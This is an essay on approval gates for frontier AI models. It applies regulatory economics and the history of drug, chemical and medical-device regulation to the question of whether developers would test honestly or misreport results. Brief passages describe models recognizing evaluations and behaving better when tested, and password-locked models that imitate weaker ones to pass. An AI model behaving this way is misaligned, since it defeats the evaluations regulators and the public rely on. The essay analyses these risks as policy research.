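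Both chief executives now say that goodwill isn't enough. Amodei wants laws on risk assessment and testing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders complain of having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They argue that common standards would spare careful companies a competitive disadvantage. These statements fit the view that a gate would add the most testing where competition is fierce or a developer cares less about safety than these two say they do. It might add few tests at OpenAI and Anthropic when competition is weaker. Even the testing they already do may partly reflect the threat of regulation, since Congress is debating what to require.

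### What drug companies tested before and after 1962

American drug law offers a rough historical test of whether firms follow the list. The 1938 act required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and according to *Certified Safe*, it even prevented regulators from running or verifying efficacy tests themselves. The 1962 amendments required evidence of efficacy too. They also ended approval by default, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had missed its deadline.

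The new requirement also covered drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938, so the agency had to determine which ones worked. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene expert panels, then spent many years acting on their judgments in a programme called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation. By 1984 the programme had covered 3,443 products. The FDA found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 cases were still open.

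Almost a third of the products had passed a safety gate and then stayed on sale without adequate evidence that they worked. Patients pay for efficacy, so it isn't a public risk in the sense used above, and a company whose drug visibly failed would lose sales. But many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases can't easily tell whether the drug helped. Companies could therefore neglect a failure that customers cared about but couldn't observe. They would have even less reason to look for dangers to people who aren't their customers.

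In the review, "not effective" meant that a product lacked good evidence for its claimed uses by the standards of the 1960s and later, so some of these products may still have helped people. The review also had no comparison group of companies that faced no gate, so it can't show whether the safety requirement drew money away from efficacy tests or just did nothing to encourage them.

Thalidomide, the drug behind the 1962 amendments, is evidence against expecting the list to improve in the right places. It was an effective sedative that caused birth defects, yet Congress responded mainly by requiring proof of efficacy. The drug also reached American patients without approval, because its distributor gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trial use, as the 1938 act allowed. Salvador counts 17 abnormal births in the United States.

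Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American companies introduced fewer new drugs after the law required proof of efficacy. Introductions of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before, fell from just over 40 a year in 1951 to 1962 to about 16 a year in 1963 to 1970. Using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, he predicted that introductions would have stayed roughly level without the amendments, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He also found little sign that the drugs introduced after the amendments were better. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

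Economists have challenged both halves of this calculation. The number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison because its rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law must explain a good part of the decline, although the law seems to have made it considerably worse.

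McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's account of the benefits. Peltzman had inferred the quality of drugs largely from how demand for them changed as doctors gained experience. This method is valid only if experience reveals which drugs work, and the 1,051 ineffective products suggest that doctors' experience often didn't. Peltzman's count also treats a major advance and a minor variation on an existing drug as equal losses.

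The argument over cost doesn't affect the narrower point that the law changed what companies tested. It required them to run efficacy trials, which market pressure hadn't led them to do for many products.

The list for AI will be harder to write, and any list written today will leave out something important. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators mostly know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have measured that risk well enough for regulators to attach probabilities to it. The FDA's standards also developed alongside advances in pharmacology and trial design. With frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell see what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a sensible probability on the harms or even name them all.

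### When the list draws effort away from everything else

An incomplete list may do worse than leave gaps. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides effort between two tasks, when the employer can measure the results of only one. The employee does some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of interest or pride. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the employee works harder at it, but may take some of that effort from the other task. The best size for the bonus is proportional to

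B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and k is how much unmeasured effort the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If k is zero, the unmeasured task doesn't matter to the choice. If k × B₂ is as large as B₁, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all, even though it can measure the first task perfectly well. Holmström and Milgrom's example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may therefore neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

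An AI developer is in a similar position because it already tests for some dangers that no regulator has listed. Suppose a safety team has 12 weeks before a release and chooses to spend six on tests that are on the regulator's list and six looking for other dangers. If the harm avoided is 100 × √(weeks on listed tests) + 200 × √(weeks on other dangers), each extra week helps less than the one before, and the team avoids 735 units of harm. If a gate then requires nine weeks of listed tests, only three remain for other dangers and the total falls to 646, so the public is worse off even though the developer has done everything the regulator asked.

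The result assumes that the team cannot grow. If the developer hires enough people to add three weeks of work, the team does its nine weeks of listed tests and keeps its six weeks of open-ended search. That reduces k to zero and raises the harm avoided to 790. Developers this rich can pay for more testers over a year or two, but k is probably well above zero in the last weeks before a launch, when the same few specialists in biology or cybersecurity have to do all the work.

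A gate also distorts developers' work less than a bonus does in one respect. A bonus keeps rewarding better scores, but a developer gains nothing from exceeding a gate's requirement and can return to other work once it passes. The gate therefore diverts no more effort from other work than it takes to pass, unless the regulator keeps raising the requirement.

A poorly chosen measure can mislead testers even when they have plenty of time. OpenAI's leaders have proposed safety requirements that apply once a model passes a capability threshold, judged by perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the threshold relied too heavily on perplexity, a developer could use reasoning to make a model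 far more capable without triggering the requirements.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. For AI, the developer could run the listed tests while independent testers look for other problems without a list. A regulator can also write a new list for each model, as Salvador's regulator would during training, though this makes the requirements harder to predict.

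### Should developers know the tests in advance?

If a developer knows exactly which questions the regulator will ask, it can train the model to answer them well without removing the underlying danger. Secret tests make this harder, but they can also leave a developer with no idea how to prepare.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares deciding whether to disclose what a test covers to deciding whether to tell drivers where the police are waiting. An invented example based on the same idea shows when secrecy works. Ten dangers matter, but a regulator can test for only two. Addressing each danger costs the developer 10, and failing a test costs it 100 in delay. If the regulator names the two tests, the developer addresses those two dangers and ignores the other eight. If the regulator keeps them secret, each danger has a one-in-five chance of being tested.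 Ignoring a danger then costs 20 on average, more than the 10 needed to address it, so the developer addresses all ten.

If a failed test costs the developer only 40, ignoring a danger costs 8 on average when the tests are secret. Fixing it costs 10, so the developer fixes nothing. Naming the two tests would at least get two dangers fixed. Secrecy therefore works well for a regulator that can refuse approval and make refusal expensive, but a regulator with few tests and mild penalties gets more dangers fixed by publishing its tests.

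Frontier models add a reason to keep tests secret that doesn't apply to drugs or drivers. A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to the OpenAI findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Publishing tests probably makes the problem worse, because their text can end up in the training data for later models. Keeping the questions secret is only a partial solution, since a model may also recognize that an unfamiliar situation is artificial.

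The regulator can publish the requirement and the standard of proof but keep the test questions private. For example, it could announce that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. A developer would then know which dangers to work on but couldn't prepare for only a handful of prompts. This would preserve most of the benefit that Henry and Ottaviani found in announcing a standard before the research begins. It also fits Salvador's advice that regulators build a private collection of tests to check the developer's own. The regulator would have to keep renewing the collection, because a developer that runs the questions on its own computers can record them.

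## What happens when the regulator takes the developer's records as true?

Checking test results takes staff, time and access to the model, so a legislature that wants a light regime may prefer an approval gate without such checks. Near the end of *Certified Safe*, Salvador suggests considering a gate where the regulator would decide solely on the firm's submitted records, "taken to be true (i.e., without significant verification efforts)". He thinks a firm might still expand its testing, because more testing could speed up approval or make it more certain.

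He offers no model or data for this conjecture, and claims only that a firm "may" test more. But earlier in *Certified Safe*, he writes that effective regulation is impossible if regulators can't rely on the data behind their decisions, and that applicants may report false results to secure approval or get it sooner. So by his account, the same rewards that may lead a developer to test more may also tempt it to lie about the results.

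### Four ways to fill a file

Suppose the regulator approves any model whose file contains good enough test results. A developer can run demanding tests and report every result, run them and report only the good results, run easy tests, or make up the results. *The importance of being honest* (Klein, 2016) studies a similar choice, in which an agent who is supposed to explore a hypothesis can instead shirk or use a known method to produce fake successes.

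The most common temptation is probably to run easy tests, because this involves no lie. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies might have incentives to make their evaluations not rigorous enough, so that their systems are less likely to fail. Outside testers might do the same if companies prefer to work with whoever offers the easier test. To see how dangerous a model might become, testers often have to make it better at a task first, for instance by giving it extra training or tools for browsing the internet. A developer that stops this work early saves money and gets a more reassuring result, without having to design a bad test on purpose.

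In the earlier worked example, a dangerous release costs the developer 100 and society 2,000 (in millions of dollars). Suppose that making up a convincing record costs 1, and that running a real test too easy for any model to fail also costs 1.

| What the developer does | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost | Is the record false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs full tests and reports them | 23.7 | 42.7 | No |
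| Runs basic tests and reports them | 12.9 | 145.9 | No |
| Runs a test no model can fail | 11 | 201 | No |
| Makes up the results | 11, plus any penalty | 201 | Yes |

A useless test costs the developer as much as a made-up record and carries no risk of punishment. So if the regulator accepts whatever tests a developer chooses to run, the developer has no need to lie, and the public gains nothing from its honesty. Penalties for lying matter only when the regulator requires specific tests that are expensive to run.

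The table leaves out the 500 from deployment because the developer collects it in every row. A large reward gives the developer a strong reason to file a good record, whether or not it is true. Faster review has the same effect. Suppose a file with full tests gets through review a week sooner than one with basic tests, and a week is worth 20. Full tests cost the developer only 10.8 more than basic ones, so an honest developer would run them, as Salvador expects. But a made-up report of full tests gets through just as quickly, and before any penalty it costs 12.7 less than running them.

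### What can a regulator learn from a statement?

A regulator that can't check files could at least read them skeptically. How much it would learn depends on what lying costs the developer.

Economists call statements cheap talk when lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision, when the two want somewhat different decisions. In the model, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and it generally tells the receiver more when their interests are closer.

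In an invented example, a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the model is dangerous, and the developer wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed exact reports, the developer would understate every danger by 0.1. The most the developer can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator sets safeguards at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator sets them at 0.85. A developer whose model sits exactly at 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85. Developers with safer models do better by saying "below" and those with more dangerous models by saying "above", so both tell the truth.

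The developer can distinguish up to five ranges if the two sides' wishes differ by 0.02, but it can convey nothing once they differ by 0.25 or more.

A yes-or-no gate allows even less communication than this example. Almost every developer wants a yes, however dangerous its model. If a claim won approval for a safe model, the developer of a dangerous one would make the same claim. A skeptical regulator would therefore learn nothing from claims that any developer could make, and would have to give every developer the same answer, so the gate would add no reason to test.

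A developer's statements are far more informative when it can be vague but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller can't claim more than a box contains. If he says it holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. So even a seller with few apples does best to state the exact number.

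Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for "games of persuasion," in which an interested party selects data to influence a decision. His examples include a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. The firm discloses everything because the regulator assumes that anything missing is very unfavorable.

This is encouraging for gates in general but less so for a weak one. A regulator that takes the developer's records as true may also fail to ask what the developer left out. In both theories, suspicion about missing results makes firms disclose, so without it a developer can omit its worst test result and be no worse off.

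Even a regulator with no staff to check anything can insist on claims specific enough for somebody to disprove. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient can verify, with the claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to disprove. "The model is safe" is similarly vague. A former employee or a later investigator could disprove a claim such as "The model completed 3 of 40 listed attack tasks, using these tools, on this date" if it were false.

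Most real filings fall between cheap talk and proof, because a developer can lie but may have reasons not to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) names three deterrents: penalties after random checks, the expense of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. In its model, almost everybody exaggerates. Claims are heavily inflated and reveal little when the deterrents are very weak, but they approach the truth as the deterrents become very strong.

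Suppose a developer gains 10 for each extra point on its reported safety score and loses e² by exaggerating by e points. It exaggerates by 5 points, because beyond that, it would lose more from another point than it would gain. If the loss from lying is ten times as large, it exaggerates by half a point. In Kartik's model, the receiver knows that senders inflate and discounts their claims. This puts pressure on honest senders to inflate too, because telling the truth makes them look worse than they are. A regulator that takes scores at face value would, in the first case, think the model is 5 points safer than it is.

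A pass mark increases the temptation to lie because deployment can depend on a few points. If the mark is 80, deployment is worth 500 and overstating a score by e points still costs e², a developer would claim a score of 80 for any model that really scores between about 58 and 80. If lying cost ten times as much, the lower limit would rise to about 73.

### How expensive does a lie have to be?

The worked example gives a rough answer. Making up a record costs 1 and leaves the developer with an expected loss of 10, because it releases an untested model. The developer must also count the expected penalty, meaning the chance that someone exposes the lie multiplied by the penalty for it. The total is

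11 + q × P

where q is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty. Real basic tests cost the developer 12.9, so they beat a made-up record once the expected penalty exceeds 1.9. Real full tests cost 23.7, so they need an expected penalty of more than 12.7.

| Penalty for a false record | Chance of exposure needed if the gate requires basic tests | Chance of exposure needed if the gate requires full tests |
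|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | 1.9% | 12.7% |
| 500 (the whole value of the deployment) | 0.4% | 2.5% |

A fine of 10 cannot make full tests worthwhile, even if the regulator catches every liar. A fine of 100 is enough if the developer expects someone to expose about one false record in eight. If the developer would lose its entire deployment for lying, a one-in-forty chance of exposure is enough.

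The last figure is somewhat optimistic, because a developer usually earns money between the release and the exposure. If it has earned half of the 500 by then, it loses only 250, and the necessary chance of exposure doubles to about 5%. But a developer that plans to file for another model next year has more to lose than the current model. *Certified Safe* lists closer scrutiny of future applications among the possible penalties.

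On these numbers, Salvador's conjecture holds for cheap, basic tests. With a fine of 100 and a 2% chance of exposure, a weak gate would get the developer to run basic tests it would otherwise skip, and society's expected cost would fall from 200 to 145.9 at very little public expense. The conjecture would fail for full tests, which would cut the expected cost to 42.7, unless exposure were much more likely or the fine much larger. If the regulator demanded full tests anyway, the developer would make up the record, and the public would be as unsafe as with no gate. Demanding more evidence without raising the expected penalty for lying could therefore lead to less testing.

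The thresholds in the example depend on invented costs, and real demanding tests could be cheaper relative to a developer's revenue. But the threshold for any test is roughly what the developer would save by not running it, so the tests that cost the most and help the developer least need the most protection against lies. These probably include tests for harms to strangers.

A regulator can also make forgery more expensive. If it required enough supporting material to raise the cost of a convincing fake from 1 to 14, the developer would run the full tests even with no penalty. Making forgery expensive is harder for AI than for many other products. *Certified Safe* notes that drug trials and flight tests are physical events that people can observe, which isn't necessarily true of experiments on a model. A developer's records might consist of thousands of conversations between a tester and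 a model, and a language model can write plausible ones very cheaply.

People's dislike of lying may do more to make a weak gate effective than any fine. Kartik cites experiments on lying, as well as evidence that people often communicate more truthfully than theories of cheap talk predict. Some developers would skip expensive tests if the law let them, but wouldn't sign a report of tests they never ran. A weak gate changes what those developers do. It has little effect on developers that already run the tests voluntarily or are willing to forge the results. Nobody has measured how many developers belong in each group, and the numbers could change when a company is losing to a rival.

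### Reporting only the good results

A developer can mislead a regulator using only true statements. Suppose the gate requires one passing result on a named test. A safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30%, with results varying by chance from run to run. Before the test, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer runs the test once and reports a pass, that chance falls to 3.6%.

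If the developer can run the test up to three times and report only a pass, a dangerous model will pass at least once with probability 66%, and a safe one almost certainly will. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous is then 6.8%. If the developer can repeat the test without limit, every model eventually passes, so a pass gives the regulator no information. A regulator that sees one pass and assumes it was the only run will put the chance of danger at 3.6% in all of these cases.

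The developer's own knowledge makes this worse. If its model fails once and then passes, the true chance that the model is dangerous is about 21%. The developer's expected loss from releasing it is about 21, less than the 30 a fix would cost, so it releases the model and reports only the pass. Society's expected harm is about 410. The developer has tested more than an honest one would have, as Salvador conjectured. Because the record contains only a true result, no penalty for false statements applies, however large.

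Milgrom shows that selective reporting also occurs when the buyer is suspicious but has limited time. If the seller has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k, the seller reports the k most favorable. The buyer assumes the missing pieces are no better than the worst it has seen, but it never learns what they were. A small agency facing thousands of pages of evaluations would be in much the same position.

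Inconclusive tests give developers another excuse for not reporting results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, because the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. For example, if half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive, a buyer who hears nothing should believe that the product has a one-in-six chance of being good. If every test were conclusive, silence would mean that the product was bad.

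This excuse is unusually believable for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that a rigorous science of AI evaluation doesn't yet exist. A developer can discard an alarming result on the grounds that the test was badly built, and it may be right. But it has a much stronger reason to look for faults in a test its model failed than in one its model passed.

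A developer can also report accurate results for a different model from the one it sells. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a password. A developer could test the locked version, report the results accurately and sell the unlocked one. More simply, it could remove some of the safety training after approval to make the model more useful to customers. In both cases, everything in the filing would still be true if it didn't identify exactly which version the developer tested.

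In theory, selective reporting can lead to more useful testing. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* studies a sender who can prove each result it reports to a receiver who can't see how much research it did. The sender has to do more research than it would if the receiver could see its effort, and in the main case it discloses everything it finds. For AI, this plausibly means that a developer who reports only a few results looks as if it is hiding others, so it has to run as many tests as the regulator expects. The extra research can benefit society, and when it does, a duty to disclose every result can do harm by removing the incentive to do that research.

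This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that records alone can increase testing. But it applies only when the developer can't make up results and the regulator suspects it of hiding some, and neither is true under a weak gate. A regulator could meet the second condition with little effort by publishing how many runs it expects for each kind of test and refusing any file that contains fewer.

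The regulator could also require the results of every run of a listed test and a signed statement that none is missing. Milgrom's full disclosure result depends on the buyer being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and a regulator with a weak gate can't verify it. But the signature makes an omission a false statement, so the developer in the example would risk a penalty for hiding its failed run, as it would for making up a pass.

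A rule that makes developers report bad results should probably cover only the tests on the regulator's list. Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose everything can make firms avoid learning about their products. A developer can't avoid tests that it needs for approval, but it could easily drop its voluntary research into other dangers if it had to report every bad result.

### Who would expose a false record?

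At a weak gate, the regulator doesn't look for lies, so exposure depends on other people. Employees are the most promising source because they know about a false record even if the model never harms anyone. In August 2015, for example, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators that the company's cars contained devices for cheating emissions tests.

Suppose ten people know that a developer made up its results, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%, which is enough to make full tests worthwhile with a penalty of 100. If only five people know, the chance falls to just under 10%, which isn't enough. A demanding test usually involves many people, and it is hard to convince a whole team that they ran a test when they didn't. But colleagues who fear the same employer are likely to stay silent together, so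 the real chance may be lower than calculated here.

*Certified Safe* describes employees at AI companies who could forfeit their company shares if they spoke to the government about dangerous activities. Salvador recommends rewarding whistleblowers and protecting them more strongly against retaliation. For instance, companies would not be able to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away financial benefits that employees had already earned. He notes that ordinary protections would cover reports of illegal conduct once a law defined what was illegal.

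A weak gate helps even if nobody reads the files. Without a gate, an employee who knows that the company skipped a test has no violation to report. If the company must file a record of the test and files a false one, the employee can report that, and the record is evidence. This advantage disappears if the law lets companies choose which results to file. An employee may find it shameful that the company reported one pass and left out 20 failed runs, but the company has broken no rule.

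Bommasani and colleagues also treat company disclosure as only a start. They call their approach "trust but verify" and recommend protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators legal protection, so that the public can learn more than developers choose to disclose. An outside evaluator who can test a released model without fear of a lawsuit might find that it behaves very differently from the model described in the developer's records.

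Accidents can also expose false records, but only a tenth of untested models in the worked example are dangerous, so accidents alone can never expose more than 10% of the developers that invent their results. Suppose every dangerous release leads to an accident, and investigators always discover whether the developer ran the tests it reported. If the penalty is below about 97, the developer invents all its results. Between 97 and 140, it runs basic tests and reports them as full ones, because basic tests make an accident less likely. Above 140, it runs the full tests. If investigators discover the truth only half the time, both thresholds double.

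Accidents also don't prove that anyone lied. Even an honest developer that runs full tests has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model, compared with 10% for one that made up its record. Investigators need the developer's original data to tell a forged test from an honest one that missed the danger. Bommasani and colleagues propose systems for reporting harmful incidents, which would give investigators a place to start. For the worst dangers, an investigation after the accident would come too late to protect anyone from that model, though it could still deter the next developer.

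Filed records could make liability work better. Proving that a company never ran a test it reported should often be easier than proving negligence, since a court doesn't need to know how the model works. The penalty for lying also doesn't have to match the harm. In the example with accidents, a penalty of 140 was enough to make the developer run the full tests, although a dangerous release does 2,000 worth of harm to society. A developer could often pay the smaller amount when it could never pay the larger. False records therefore seem a natural target for the liability that Salvador would keep alongside certification.

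For some dangers, regulators could do without the developer's records. Grossman considers products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify, such as a car's when the buyer can't tell how well it was built. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, which anyone can observe, and buyers infer from a partial warranty that the seller is hiding something. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay a fixed sum if its model caused a listed kind of harm. In the worked example, a promise of 180, on top of the 100 the developer already loses, would make full tests the cheapest choice whatever the developer wrote in its file. The promise would work only for harms that somebody could trace to the model. A company whose network went down might find the attacker's conversations with the model, but investigators of an epidemic might never learn that whoever made the pathogen had used a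 model.

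## What did firms do when other regulators relied on their records?

Chemical companies, medical device makers, Boeing and Volkswagen have all dealt with regulators that decided largely on evidence from the companies themselves. Their conduct is the closest evidence available on how AI developers might treat a weak approval gate. This evidence is limited because the industries differ in many ways besides their regulators, and lies that nobody discovered aren't in the public record. But auditors, prosecutors and legislators have examined these cases closely, and the companies' failures differ according to what the rules demanded.

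### European chemicals: no data, no market

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, took effect in June 2007. A company must register a chemical with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before it can make or import a tonne or more of it a year. The company files a dossier on the chemical's properties, hazards and uses, with more data required for larger tonnages. It can run the tests itself, buy results from others, or argue that it doesn't need them. Before issuing a registration number, ECHA checks only that the dossier is complete. It assesses whether the contents are sound in a later compliance check, which the law at first required for only 5% of dossiers.

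This is close to the gate on unverified records that Salvador suggests, and it brought in data. Older EU rules had let more than 100,000 chemicals on the market by 1981 stay there without new tests. According to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), the agency's database held 67,005 registrations from 12,242 companies by the end of 2017, covering 17,143 substances. REACH also led to new tests. Companies must submit a proposal before running some of the more demanding studies, and by then ECHA had examined 1,348 proposals and issued decisions requesting 1,588 tests.

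The quality of the dossiers was much less impressive. In ten years ECHA checked 1,952 of 42,393 dossiers, or 4.6%. It found at least one gap in 69% of the checked dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes a year, and in 77% of those for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. *ECHA's New Strategy to Ensure Data Quality in REACH Registrations*, by Ylä-Mononen, had also put the first figure at 69% at the end of 2013. But ECHA picked most of these dossiers because it suspected gaps, so the typical dossier was probably better.

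Two studies by the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment give a fairer picture because they didn't select dossiers on suspicion. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) assessed 1,814 dossiers for chemicals in the highest tonnage band on eight topics, such as damage to genes, effects on reproduction and breakdown in the environment. They found 58% deficient on at least one topic and only one dossier in order on all eight. They couldn't reach a verdict on the remaining 42%, often because the company had used data on another chemical or had given a reason for leaving out a test.

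In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) also checked dossiers for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and examined 500 randomly chosen ones more closely. Averaged over the eight topics, 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% didn't, and 31% remained undecided. The worst topic was toxicity to wildlife, where 46% of the entries were deficient, so at least 46% of the dossiers had a defect. The German reviewers' verdicts aren't the same as ECHA's legal ones. The reviewers also judged companies' reasons for not testing mainly on form, so a scientifically poor argument with the right paperwork could pass.

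Companies filled many of the entries without running the standard test. Oertel and colleagues found an accepted standard test on the registered chemical in only 12% of entries, while in 57% the company used substitute data or gave a reason for not testing. The most common substitute was "read-across", in which a company argues that test results for a similar chemical apply to its own. The reviewers accepted 61% of these arguments and rejected 17%. The law intended some of this, since REACH promotes alternatives to animal testing. But read-across is usually much cheaper than a new study, and a company that expects nobody to check its argument has little reason to make it a good one.

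Springer and colleagues also found many dossiers in which the material the company had tested didn't match the chemical it had registered. An AI developer creates the same mismatch if it tests one version of its model and sells another.

The dossiers also went out of date. The law requires companies to update a registration when they learn of a new hazard or use, but by the end of 2017 they had never updated about two-thirds of their registrations. Between 2015 and 2017, an average of 13.4% of substances received an update each year. The prospect of a check seems to have helped. ECHA found that an update was about 2.5 times as likely after it put a substance on a public list of planned checks, and 3 times as likely after it sent the companies a letter. However, ECHA hadn't chosen these substances at random, and it didn't measure whether the updates improved the data. After ECHA's 2017 letters,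 companies mainly revised the information on uses and tonnages.

A company generally keeps selling a chemical after ECHA finds a gap in its dossier. ECHA issues a decision listing the missing data, which the company takes two or three years on average to supply. Of the items ECHA followed up in 2017, 85% were in order. National authorities pursue companies that still don't comply. So a company that leaves out an expensive study often risks little more than having to pay for it later, which corresponds to a penalty close to zero in the earlier worked example.

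The EU responded by requiring more checks. ECHA's legal target rose from 5% to 20% of dossiers in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had covered 21% of full registrations, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Much of the apparent increase in scrutiny since 2017, which is more than fourfold, may come from the way ECHA counts. Several companies can rely on the same data, so the 301 checks in 2023 covered more than 1,750 registrations. The number of completed checks rose by about 40%, from 222 in 2017 to 313 in 2024. The 2024 checks again concentrated on dossiers that might have gaps, and JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports that they led to 208 decisions asking companies for more data.

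Nearly twenty years after REACH took effect, its records have improved but are still poor. In its latest five-year review, ECHA notes higher-quality dossiers, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Sectorial reports*. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that ECHA still lists data quality and late updates among the main problems in the same review. Some companies skip registration altogether. In a targeted enforcement project, inspectors found no registration for a third of the substances they checked in imported mixtures, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

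### American chemicals: notice without new tests

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required much less. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. It had to include any test data it already had, but it didn't have to run any tests. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could go ahead.

Few companies ran tests that the law didn't require. The EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The advocacy group EDF reports that 67% of notices contained no test data, 85% contained no health data, and more than 95% contained no data on toxicity to wildlife. GAO had already reported in *Toxic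 Substances Control Act* (1994) that the EPA usually had little or no test data on new chemicals.

GAO attributes this to the time and money that testing took. Some tests took over a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running them gained a company nothing at the EPA. Polinsky and Shavell's theory suggests another reason. The law required companies to disclose the tests they had run and report any sign of a substantial risk, but it didn't require them to look for one. Under the theory, firms facing that combination of rules prefer not to know about risks. Either explanation would be enough on its own, and the figures can't distinguish between them.

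Even before REACH, the EU required a basic set of tests for each new chemical, and companies supplied them. In 1993 the EPA and the EU used the results to check how well the EPA could predict a chemical's effects without such tests, using models that compared it with similar molecules whose effects were known. The models were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment, but worse at identifying those that break down readily. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models predicted toxicity to trout very accurately but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases.

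The EPA defended its models as a way to decide which chemicals to examine more closely. It believed they were more likely to flag a safe chemical than to miss a dangerous one, and it sent about 20% of notices for detailed review. That is a reasonable use of a small staff, but the models depend on existing tests of similar chemicals, and the law gave companies little reason to run more.

The EPA also could not easily order the missing tests. It first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce it in large amounts and that people or the environment would be substantially exposed. Showing a risk was hard without the data the tests would have produced. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

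Companies' notices could also become wrong later, even if they were honest when filed. The EPA judged likely exposure from the company's estimates of how much of the chemical it would make and what customers would use it for. After the review, a company could usually raise production or find new uses without telling the EPA. A frontier model changes at least as much after release, when customers connect it to new tools or the developer puts it into products that didn't exist during the tests.

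Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA has had to make a formal finding about a new chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it. Previously, manufacturing could begin if the EPA did not act. The reform also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, though it still didn't set a minimum list of tests for every new chemical. GAO found that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. Because companies must now wait for a finding, they bear much of the burden of a slow or understaffed review, whereas before 2016 the public bore the risk. These figures don't show whether companies now run more tests.

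### Medical devices: safe because they resemble older ones

American medical device makers have two main routes to market. Under the 510(k) process, the maker shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, usually through laboratory tests and a technical description, and often without a clinical trial. The riskiest devices normally go through premarket approval, which requires valid scientific evidence, generally including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective. The company supplies the evidence on both routes, but the FDA asks for much more of it in premarket approval and examines it more closely.

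*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in the FDA's most serious category. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval, the stricter route. At first sight, these figures suggest that the stricter route works far better.

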